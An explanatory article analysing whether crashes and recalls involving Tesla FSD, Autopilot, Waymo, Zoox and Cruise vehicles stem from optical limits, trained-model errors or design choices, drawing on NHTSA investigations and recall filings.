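Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different failures. If FSD lost track of a vehicle, its images must at some point have contained enough information to detect one. Either the view then got worse, which would be an optical cause, or the software dropped a vehicle that was still visible. If FSD never detected the vehicle, we don't know whether its images ever contained enough information to detect it. NHTSA does not publish a count of each kind of failure, so we can't determine the cause of any single crash from the phrase.

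### Conditions the car "cannot clear"

In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA limits reduced visibility to circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". A footnote explains that wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. An ordinary drive at night therefore doesn't count, and the two Ford crashes probably wouldn't either.

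The obstructions a car can't remove are closer to an optical cause than the rest of NHTSA's definition suggests. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the car, and no camera setting can undo that. But NHTSA's criterion is whether the car can remove the obstruction, while an optical cause depends on whether enough information gets through. A good model may still find a truck in thin fog, for example, even though the car can't clear the fog.

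Glare does not fit the definition of reduced visibility neatly, because how much of it a car can handle depends on its camera and software. Shortening the exposure reduces glare but loses detail in shadow, and when a car drives towards a low sun, the sides of other vehicles that face the car are in shadow. The same sunset might count as reduced visibility for a 2019 Model 3 but not for a 2026 one.

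### How software can miss its own blindness

Glare can erase a truck from a camera image, but software can detect the glare itself by counting the pixels at their maximum value. If half the pixels where the road should be are saturated, the software can't determine whether a truck is there, but it can treat "no truck detected" in that area as very weak evidence.

Fog is harder to measure, but a camera can do it. Contrast falls with distance d as C = C₀e^(−βd), where C₀ is the contrast close up and β depends on the thickness of the fog. If a painted lane dash 20 metres ahead has a contrast of 44 percent with the road, and an identical dash at 50 metres has 18 percent, then β is ln(44/18)/30, or about 0.03 per metre. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 percent of C₀, which in this fog is ln(20)/0.03, or about 100 metres.

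A car at 70 mph needs 70 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and it travels another 63 metres if the driver takes two seconds to respond. At 133 metres, the total stopping distance, a vehicle with 50 percent contrast close up has less than 1 percent contrast in the fog. By the time the vehicle becomes visible, the driver can no longer stop in time and an alert is nearly useless, so the system has to warn the driver when it detects fog, before it detects the vehicle.

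When a system fails to detect that its camera image is degraded, the cause is therefore seldom purely optical. Glare or fog triggers the failure by making the image measurably worse, but the software then mishandles that image. Exceptions occur when a car comes over a crest into a low sun and has no warning, or when a distant bank of dust can look like a pale hillside. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Comparing those intervals with the time of each crash would show whether the conditions changed too fast or the software was slow.

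Determining whether the failure was learned or designed requires more evidence. NHTSA's letter covers two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the counts of correct and false alarms, and the threshold at which the detector triggers. It also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers the detector. These requests imply that at least part of the detector is a trained model. NHTSA separately asks for the software logic around it.

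A hypothetical detector scores each image from 0 (clear) to 1 (blind), and engineers have set it to warn the driver at 0.8. If an image full of glare scores 0.2, the model has misread it and the cause is learned. If the image scores 0.9 but the driver gets no warning, because the software only logged the event or waited for more frames, that points to a design cause. The cause is harder to identify if the image scores 0.7. The cut-off looks responsible, because the model detected some loss of visibility but the score was too low to trigger a warning. However, a better model might have scored the same image at 0.95. Investigators would need to know how many clear images also score 0.7. If hardly any do, the engineers set the cut-off too high.

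Tesla may have had a reason to limit its cars' responses to poor visibility. A driver who is warned at every sunset will soon ignore the warnings, and a car that slows down each time may be hit from behind. NHTSA has asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking that followed, and how many more real cases the system missed as a result. It has also asked about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. That design decision would be relevant to any crash in which the detector worked but the driver didn't notice the alert.

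Tesla can less easily defend these crashes as outside the system's intended scope than it could the crashes with crossing trucks. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether such statements are accurate. Although advertisements aren't specifications, these claims will make it hard for Tesla to argue that fog was outside FSD's operational design domain.

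Warnings also have limits. The driver near Rimrock was facing the same sun as the camera, so a message saying the camera couldn't see might have told him nothing new. A lower speed would have helped more. NHTSA's original wording, about how the system *reacts*, covered slowing down more clearly than the current wording about detecting and warning, though the agency still asks whether FSD slows or brakes before it hands over control.

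### Cameras without radar

According to NHTSA, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and built its degradation detection system at that time. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* dates the removal of the forward radar to May 2021. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and he overruled them.

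People drive with eyesight alone, which is Musk's best-known argument for cameras. But two drivers near Rimrock had already collided in the glare before the Tesla arrived. People cope with a low sun largely by slowing down, as the car in the right lane did. So the comparison supports cameras only if the software can also detect when the cameras can't see, which is the ability NHTSA is questioning.

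Musk also argued, in messages to Electrek's editor, that vision had become so good "that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone were therefore safer. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on pure vision but said that no such radar existed at the time. The editor replied that it did. Musk's argument has some merit for the coarse radars of 2021, which had trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge. If a second sensor is often wrong, the software must repeatedly choose which sensor to trust, and it will sometimes choose badly.

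How much radar helps depends heavily on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose again that each sensor misses one obstacle in 10 and raises a false alarm at one sign in 1,000, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1 percent of obstacles but raises false alarms at about two signs in 1,000. If glare blinds the camera completely, the car still brakes for the 90 percent of obstacles that the radar detects. Under Tesla's 2016 rule, which required both sensors to agree, it would brake for none, so radar would have made the car no safer in a whiteout.

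Radar's usefulness also depends on whether the target is moving. A moving car ahead in fog is close to ideal for radar, because the speed shown in its echo distinguishes it from fixed objects such as bridges. Engineers have often discarded the kind of echo that a stationary 4Runner gives. The case for radar is therefore stronger for crashes in which FSD lost a moving vehicle ahead than for the crash near Rimrock.

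During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency has now asked for the communications, test records and data behind it, and wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's editor thinks it almost certainly analyzes situations that radar detects and cameras miss, and that it could show Tesla knew of a safety gap. He may be right, but he has only the title to go on, and a list of incidents from 2019 or a memo arguing against the title's claim could have the same one.

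NHTSA makes another request in the same letter that might prove more useful. It asks for any validation Tesla did in reduced visibility before or after the 2021 change, along with comparisons across versions. If the system missed more vehicles in the same kind of fog after the radar was removed, that would be direct evidence that removing it made detection worse.

### Photon counting, new cameras and three crashes out of nine

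On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a breakthrough called direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla stated that this eliminates camera degradation in glare. NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that it did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it, and in its July letter it asked for a technical description.

The phrase probably means that the neural network receives the sensor's raw counts. Cameras normally process those counts into a picture for people to view, which can lose detail. For example, a sensor might record values up to 4,095, while the processing turns everything above 3,000 white. A vehicle at 3,300 against a road at 3,600 would then be invisible in the picture, but the raw data would still contain a contrast of about 8 percent, which a network could detect. If sunlight drives both areas to 4,095, the sensor itself has saturated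 and raw counts don't help. Raw counts also can't remove flare or fog, so "eliminates" is a very strong word.

If the claim is even partly true, it changes how one should classify earlier crashes. If a software update fixed a failure in glare on the same cameras, the sensor data would already have contained the necessary information, and the processing designed by engineers would have discarded it before the model ran. The cause would then be in the design, but the video would look just as white, so a washed-out clip is not enough to establish an optical cause. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, crash by crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection.

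On the April 2026 earnings call, Musk said Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings referred to older vehicles, according to MarketBeat. TTNews, which carries Bloomberg's account, reports instead that Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles, a difference that matters to their owners. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Musk also acknowledged on the call that the computers and cameras in cars built from early 2019 to early 2023 aren't capable of unsupervised driving. That group includes 2021 Model Ys like the one near Rimrock. If Tesla needed new cameras to deal with glare, photon counting on the old ones had not eliminated the problem.

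Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock death to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

Tesla's estimate is weaker than it sounds, because an earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla had an interest in a high number. Even so, the company doesn't suggest that its update would have made a difference in six of the crashes. The estimate is informative about the cause of the other three. If new software could have recognised the degraded state from the same images, those images contained evidence of degradation, and the original software missed it because of how it was trained or designed. Tesla hasn't said publicly whether it retrained the model or moved the cut-off, so it's unclear which.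 The estimate doesn't support a conclusion about the cause of the six. Their images may have been harder to interpret, the warning may have come no earlier, or Tesla may have lacked the data to tell.

NHTSA wrote that the available data raise concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

### Autopilot at emergency scenes

Before the FSD case, NHTSA ran a much larger investigation of Autopilot. It began in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, as in Culver City, and became the engineering analysis EA22002. By the time NHTSA closed it in April 2024, the agency had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to KQED.

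NHTSA's closing analysis attributed 145 of those 467 crashes to loss of grip on slippery roads, and 111 to drivers who had accidentally switched off Autosteer and then left the road. These two groups, which made up more than half of the crashes, were not failures to see something. In the remaining 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.

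Among the crashes with enough data to judge, NHTSA found 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. In 19 of these, it was visible for at least ten seconds. A car at 70 mph covers 513 feet in five seconds and can stop in about 230 feet, so there was room to stop even after a slow reaction.

These figures count against poor visibility as a general explanation, because neither fog nor a bend had hidden the hazards from drivers until the last moment. The evidence about the camera is less direct, since NHTSA assessed what a driver could have seen. Where investigators judged visibility from the Tesla's own video, the camera had recorded the hazard, so an optical cause is unlikely at those distances. Where they relied on the road layout, they established only that nothing blocked the view, and the camera might still have had trouble with a dark scene or with flare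 from emergency lights.

Video from some of the emergency-scene crashes provides more direct evidence. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in 2022, it reported that in the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. Most of the first 11 crashes happened after dark, often near flashing lights, flares or an illuminated arrow board. Such scenes are visible despite the darkness, and the video suggests that the failures came mainly from what the system had learned or how it was designed. Flashing lights may still trigger failures, and researchers have tested this in the laboratory.

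NHTSA never tried to determine whether the cause was optical or learned. It focused on Autopilot's weak measures for keeping drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled its cars to strengthen them. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained to the Associated Press that the agency had not looked at why the Teslas weren't seeing and stopping for emergency vehicles. His criticism is fair if the goal is to learn what went wrong in the software. NHTSA could reply that it had found a defect it could act on, and that better supervision would help whatever the cause. But when it closed the case in April 2024, it opened a new one to find out whether the remedy was working.

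The crashes in the two investigations can't be combined to estimate how often the cause is optical. NHTSA selected the nine FSD crashes because visibility was poor, so it follows from the selection that all nine had an optical trigger. It collected the Autopilot crashes without regard to glare or fog, and in at least 59 of them visibility was good enough for a driver.

### What the public reports leave out

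Seven of the nine FSD crashes have report numbers under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The public can download these reports, but companies may withhold what they consider confidential business information, and Tesla has generally redacted the crash narrative and the software version. The remaining fields include the place, date, speed, and checkboxes for weather and light. Readers cannot tell from entries such as "clear" and "daylight" where the sun was in the image or whether a van was visible in front of it.

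*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two crashes in which a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. The car may have stopped because its driver had stopped responding, or it may have braked for something that wasn't there. Only the second would be a perception failure. Reporters, including Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, have tried to fill such gaps from other sources. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deaths that November and raised the same complaint about redacted federal records. This reporting can establish that a crash happened and that a system was reported as engaged, but it can't recover the images.

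Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because a search for crashes in which the car logged poor visibility would miss those where degradation detection failed. In its July letter, NHTSA guards against this by also asking for crashes where poor visibility was discovered only afterwards or was alleged by a customer. It counts FSD as engaged if it was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash, so a crash is still included if FSD handed control to the driver within that period.

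The nine crashes are a minimum count of known cases and can't be turned into a rate. A Tesla representative said in April 2026 that customers had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD, but nobody has published how many of those miles were in fog or into a low sun.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. The requests about training data, cut-offs and software logic kept the August deadline. As of early December, neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers, and NHTSA has not announced a recall or the end of its investigation. Tesla may ask for confidential treatment of anything it submits, in which case the public would get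 a redacted copy. NHTSA aims to finish the engineering analysis within 18 months, by September 2027.

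## Perception recalls of driverless cars with lidar

A Tesla using FSD relies only on cameras to detect its surroundings. When it hits a stopped car at sunset, nobody outside the company can rule out that the cameras recorded nothing useful. Driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. If one of these taxis still hits a pole or gate, camera optics are a less likely explanation for the collision.

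### What the extra sensors rule out

A perception failure in a driverless car with lidar has an optical cause only if every sensor that could have shown the hazard lacked the information needed to detect it. Glare rarely meets this condition, because lidar usually kept working in the overexposed scenes that Zendel and colleagues examined. If a car with cameras and lidar misses a truck in glare, the lidar probably delivered usable data about the truck.

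The argument for pairing cameras with lidar is much weaker in fog, smoke and spray, which affect both sensors. If each sensor misses one hazard in 10 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 100. But if the same thick patches of fog cause both to fail, they could both miss close to one in 10. The car would then depend mainly on its radar.

Cameras also capture some information that lidar does not. Lidar can measure the shape of a school bus but cannot detect whether its red lights are flashing, and it can locate a road sign much more easily than it can read one. For detecting flashing lights and reading signs, a car with lidar depends on its cameras almost as heavily as a Tesla does.

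Waymo's cars also use detailed maps, keep to chosen areas and run different software from Tesla's, so a difference in crash rates would not measure the value of lidar. The recalls can show which kinds of failure remain when a car has lidar. Uber's car in Tempe, which also carried lidar, had earlier hit a pedestrian it had detected.

### Recalls from 2024 to 2026

A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA, called a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it. Waymo and Zoox own their cars and run much the same software on all of them, so a recall often covers the whole fleet. The number of vehicles recalled is therefore a poor measure of how often the failure occurred.

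The table gives the date on which each company first reported the recall. The stage that failed is an inference from the company's description.

| Reported | Company and problem | Vehicles | Known incidents | Stage that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Feb 2024 | Waymo: towed pickup | 444 | 2 collisions | Prediction | Software |
| 10 June 2024 | Waymo: utility pole | 672 | 1 collision | Perception, with a gap in the map | Software and map |
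| 13 Mar 2025 | Zoox: needless hard braking | 258 | 2 collisions | Prediction in one, unclear in the other | Software |
| 1 May 2025 | Zoox: car edging out of a driveway | 270 | 1 collision | Prediction | Software |
| 12 May 2025 | Waymo: gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Perception or planning | Software |
| 22 May 2025 | Zoox: person lying beside the car | 270 | 1, without contact | Perception (tracking) | Software |
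| 10 Dec 2025 | Waymo: stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Prediction and planning | Software |
| 22 Dec 2025 | Zoox: crossing lane lines | 332 | 62 crossings | Mixed | Software, in two updates |
| 6 May 2026 | Waymo: flooded road | 3,791 | 1 | Planning | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending |
| 12 June 2026 | Waymo: freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | Perception, planning or both | Software and operational changes |
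| 8 July 2026 | Zoox: heavy smoke | 105 | 1 | Perception or planning | Software, after interim limits |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Unclear | No freeway trips; final remedy pending |

### Hazards that the cars had detected

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have incorrectly predicted how a vehicle towed in this way would move.

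Waymo doesn't describe the wrong prediction, but one could arise from assuming that a vehicle travels in the direction it points, as vehicles normally do. If a tow truck pulls a pickup straight ahead at 20 mph while the pickup points 20 degrees to one side, software that makes this assumption will expect the pickup to move sideways at about 10 feet per second. In little more than a second, it would predict that the pickup had left a 12-foot lane when it was still in it.

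The fact that two cars made the same mistake is also evidence against a sensor fault. A dirty lens or a brief reflection might cause an error in one car, but the same error in a second car minutes later would be an odd coincidence. The cars evidently shared a systematic software error. It could have come from a model trained on few examples of vehicles towed at an angle, or from a motion rule written by engineers.

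Zoox's crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 was also a failure of prediction. A car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi and then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. Overconfidence matters because the planner uses the prediction to choose a path. A cautious planner also prepares for the other car to stop if the predicted chance of it pulling out is 60 percent, but may not if the chance is 99 percent. Trained models typically produce probabilities of this kind, so the mention of confidence suggests one was involved, but Zoox doesn't say that a trained model was responsible.

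A clearer case of perception failure occurred on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that must all hold for such a collision: the perception system gives the pole a low "damage score", the map lacks a hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, the pole lies in the car's intended path, and there is no other object nearby that the car would avoid.

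Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Such a score helps a car avoid braking hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags. The software must have registered something at the pole's location in order to score it, so an optical cause is very unlikely. A learned cause is more plausible, since a trained model probably judged the object, though engineers could also have assigned the scores by hand. The missing edge on the map was a separate fault that removed a second layer of protection.

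On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit correctly judged that the water might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the system may slow without stopping on faster roads. This seems to be a design cause, though a trained planner could behave the same way. Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding, which narrowed their operational design domain but did not correct the behaviour.

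Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes of the lane crossings, including unexpected changes of route, clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection, and "mislabeled double parked vehicles". Mislabeling a detected vehicle probably has a learned cause, but Zoox doesn't say how many of the 62 crossings began with such an error.

### False alarms from a car with lidar

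Zoox's recall for hard braking involved two crashes in April 2024, in which motorcycles ran into the back of test cars that had braked too hard. According to a chronology that Zoox submitted to NHTSA, one car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and the other incorrectly predicted a collision with a motorcycle approaching from behind between lanes.

Lidar therefore hasn't removed the tradeoff between missed hazards and false alarms. Engineers who lower the threshold for braking to catch more poles and chains will also get more stops of this kind. A company can also issue a recall without admitting a defect. According to the chronology, Zoox had told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a defect, and it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) gives the size of the fleet.

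### Gates, chains and smoke

An optical cause remains possible for some of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven collisions since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either perception (how the software detected the barrier) or planning (how it responded afterwards), without settling which. The 16 collisions may not all have had the same cause.

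A thin chain is harder to detect with lidar than with a good camera. If a lidar scans in rows 0.2 degrees apart, the rows are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a level chain 2 centimetres thick can easily lie between them. At 10 metres the rows are only 3.5 centimetres apart, and as the car moves, successive scans should hit the chain several times. A car at 15 mph can stop in just over 3 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the collisions happened at about that speed, which Waymo doesn't disclose, the sensors probably delivered enough data in time, but the software may still treat a few scattered points from a chain as noise.

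Waymo installed the remedy across its fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, and says it "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo doesn't say whether that car had received the remedy.

Zoox's encounter with smoke is the best candidate for an optical cause. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into an emergency scene obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software may fail to "detect and respond to heavy smoke".

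Smoke scatters both laser light and the light that reaches a camera, so the sensor data may have contained too little information about what was behind the smoke. But the smoke itself was large and should have been visible in the data, just as fog can be measurable when the vehicle inside it is not. Failing to slow down for the smoke would then have a learned or a design cause. Zoox does not name a sensor, and it describes the update as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect smoke. The old software could evidently recognise some smoke, but it either missed this smoke or responded inadequately.

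### Stopping for a school bus and driving on

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. In the incidents covered by the school bus recall, the cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus, which suggests they had detected its flashing red lights. They then moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

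Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a software release in August 2025 that changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

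The error began in prediction and then affected planning. Waymo responded by stopping the software from ranking "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped for the bus", a priority that engineers had set. The original misjudgement had a learned cause if the new prediction method was a trained model, which is likely but unconfirmed. The prediction could still be just as wrong after the repair without causing the same violation.

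Waymo finished installing this update on 17 November 2025. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, another of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

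In Austin, a worker gave the wrong answer when asked whether the lights were lit. The question suggests that the software could not reliably detect this, even in good visibility. Lidar could not have helped much in determining whether the lamps were lit. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or published the images that the worker saw.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This alone doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the period since then is much longer. Some later incidents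 may also have had a different cause, as the one in Austin seems to have had. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

### Closed freeways

Waymo's freeway recall involves failures of both perception and planning. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

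Lidar also gives limited help with the signs, since their meaning is in the lettering. It can detect cones, which are solid objects, and the cars drove between them, so the software may have detected every cone without recognising that together they closed a lane. Waymo doesn't give the time of day or the weather for these incidents, so outsiders can't check whether darkness or glare was a trigger.

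The remedy was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them a higher priority and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo then filed the new recall along with one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem it had already addressed with new software.

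### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

A worse failure preceded all these recalls. On the evening of 2 October 2023, at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and also carried lidar and radar. It hit her, stopped briefly, and then drove on with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

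Cruise's lawyers commissioned a technical review from Exponent, an engineering firm, and Cruise published it in January 2024. According to Exponent, the software had detected the woman before the Nissan hit her, but tracked her only intermittently afterwards. The Cruise car braked slightly and hit her at about 19 mph. The software then relied on an inaccurate track of her position, so it classified the frontal collision as a side impact.

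Cruise's software could respond to a side impact by pulling the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was, so that mistake led the car to move forward, reaching 7.7 mph. A wide-angle camera on its left side still showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It finally stopped the car because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and it treated this difference as a fault in the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

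At least one camera recorded part of the woman throughout, which counts against a purely optical cause. A roof-mounted lidar can't detect a person beneath the car, but the software had just tracked someone directly ahead and should have treated her disappearance as a warning. The failure to recognise her legs beside the car probably had a learned cause, since few training images would have shown a person in that position. Pulling over was a design choice. It makes sense after a minor scrape, when a stationary car might cause a second crash, but it is dangerous when the software has lost track of the person the car hit.

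Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and said its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Better classification of impacts could achieve that, and so could a simple rule against moving after hitting a person.

Zoox found a related problem 19 months after the Cruise crash. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit an empty, stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), below 0.5 metres per second the software might stop detecting a person lying at certain positions beside the car. Those positions may have been blind spots, or the software may have stopped recognising someone the sensors could still detect.

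### What a software remedy proves

Zoox corrected this with a software update, but the update doesn't settle which explanation is right. Software can compensate for missing sensor data, so the cause could still be optical. If the rider was in a blind spot, the software could record where the person had fallen and keep the car stationary until someone checked. New software can also slow a car in smoke without improving what its sensors detect.

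A software remedy also does not prove that a trained model was at fault, because an update may contain a retrained model, a different threshold, a new rule or all of these. The June release for Waymo's freeway recall changed recognition, priorities and speed together, so even if it had worked, it would have been unclear which change mattered.

The speed of a repair is weak evidence of whether a learned model caused the error. Zoox had a software update ready for testing three days after the Las Vegas crash, and Waymo began installing its update for poles eight days after its car hit one. Engineers can change a threshold or a rule in an afternoon, while retraining and checking a large model usually takes longer. But they can also retrain a small model quickly, or add a temporary rule while they work on the model that made the error.

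The companies' own diagnoses deserve some trust, because they have the recordings and must report defects to a regulator that can question them. But they also have reason to describe failures favorably, and "incorrect prediction" sounds better than a failure to understand the scene. Waymo gave no cause in the field for it in any of the six filings cited above, though its descriptions of the defects partly explain the failures. Zoox filled in that field for the driveway crash and the fallen rider, but mostly repeated its description of the defect.

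None of these filings lists glare or darkness as a cause, and only Zoox's smoke filing mentions reduced visibility. This is moderate evidence that camera optics were not the main problem in these recalls. The filings give little information about how often trained models fail, because most of the descriptions would fit a trained model and a written rule equally well. To tell the two apart, the companies would have to run the old and new versions of each component on the recorded sensor data, changing one component at a time, and publish the results.

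## The moon and other misread traffic signals

Zoox recalled its cars after one braked for a collision that its software had wrongly predicted. In July 2021, a Tesla had a different false alarm on a highway, repeatedly displaying the moon on its screen as a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduces the Twitter post in which the driver shared a video and told Elon Musk that the car "wanted to keep slowing down".

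The video is good evidence of what the screen displayed. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) says the error recurred as the car drove, with the moon unusually yellow and low in the sky. The only evidence that the car slowed is the driver's account. His phrase could mean that the car lost speed until he pressed the accelerator, or only that it kept starting to brake. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, says the error "allegedly" made the car slow down. Another owner replied to the post with a similar video, so a fault in one car's camera is unlikely to explain the error.

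Neither Tesla nor any agency appears to have explained the incident. Jalopnik expected Tesla to fix it soon, but there is no public record of whether or how it did. NHTSA investigated needless braking in 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years, but its closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), mentions neither the moon nor traffic signals. Any account of the cause is therefore an inference, drawn mostly from geometry.

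### A yellow disc half a degree wide

The moon is about 3,474 km wide and on average 384,400 km away, so its angular width is 3,474/384,400, or 0.0090 radians (0.52 degrees). A large traffic signal lens, 305 mm across, has the same angular width at a distance of 0.305/0.0090, or about 34 metres. A hypothetical camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view would record either one as a disc about 13 pixels wide. The moon was about a day short of full when the driver posted the video, so its outline was nearly a complete circle.

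The moon could also match a traffic light's height in the image. A lens 5.5 metres above the road appears 7 degrees above the horizon to a camera 1.4 metres high and 34 metres away. Moonlight arriving at that angle crosses nearly eight times as much air as it would from directly overhead. Air scatters blue light much more than red, so over that path even clean air lets through about 18 percent of the blue light and 68 percent of the red. The moon therefore looks yellow or orange, and haze or smoke can deepen the colour.

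The camera seems to have worked properly. The moon was yellow and the car displayed a yellow light, which suggests that the moon's colour reached the software. A long exposure at night might have erased the moon's dark patches, but it might also have left a real signal's housing invisible against a black sky. In a single frame like that, size and colour alone could mislead even a good model.

A moving car captures more than one frame, however. The table compares how a real signal and the moon would look from a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph).

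| Object | Time until the car reaches it | Angular width | Height above the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 100 m away | 3.3 seconds | 0.17° | 2° |
| Signal 60 m away | 2.0 seconds | 0.29° | 4° |
| Signal 34 m away | 1.1 seconds | 0.51° | 7° |
| Signal 20 m away | 0.7 seconds | 0.87° | 12° |
| Low moon | Never | 0.52° | 7° |

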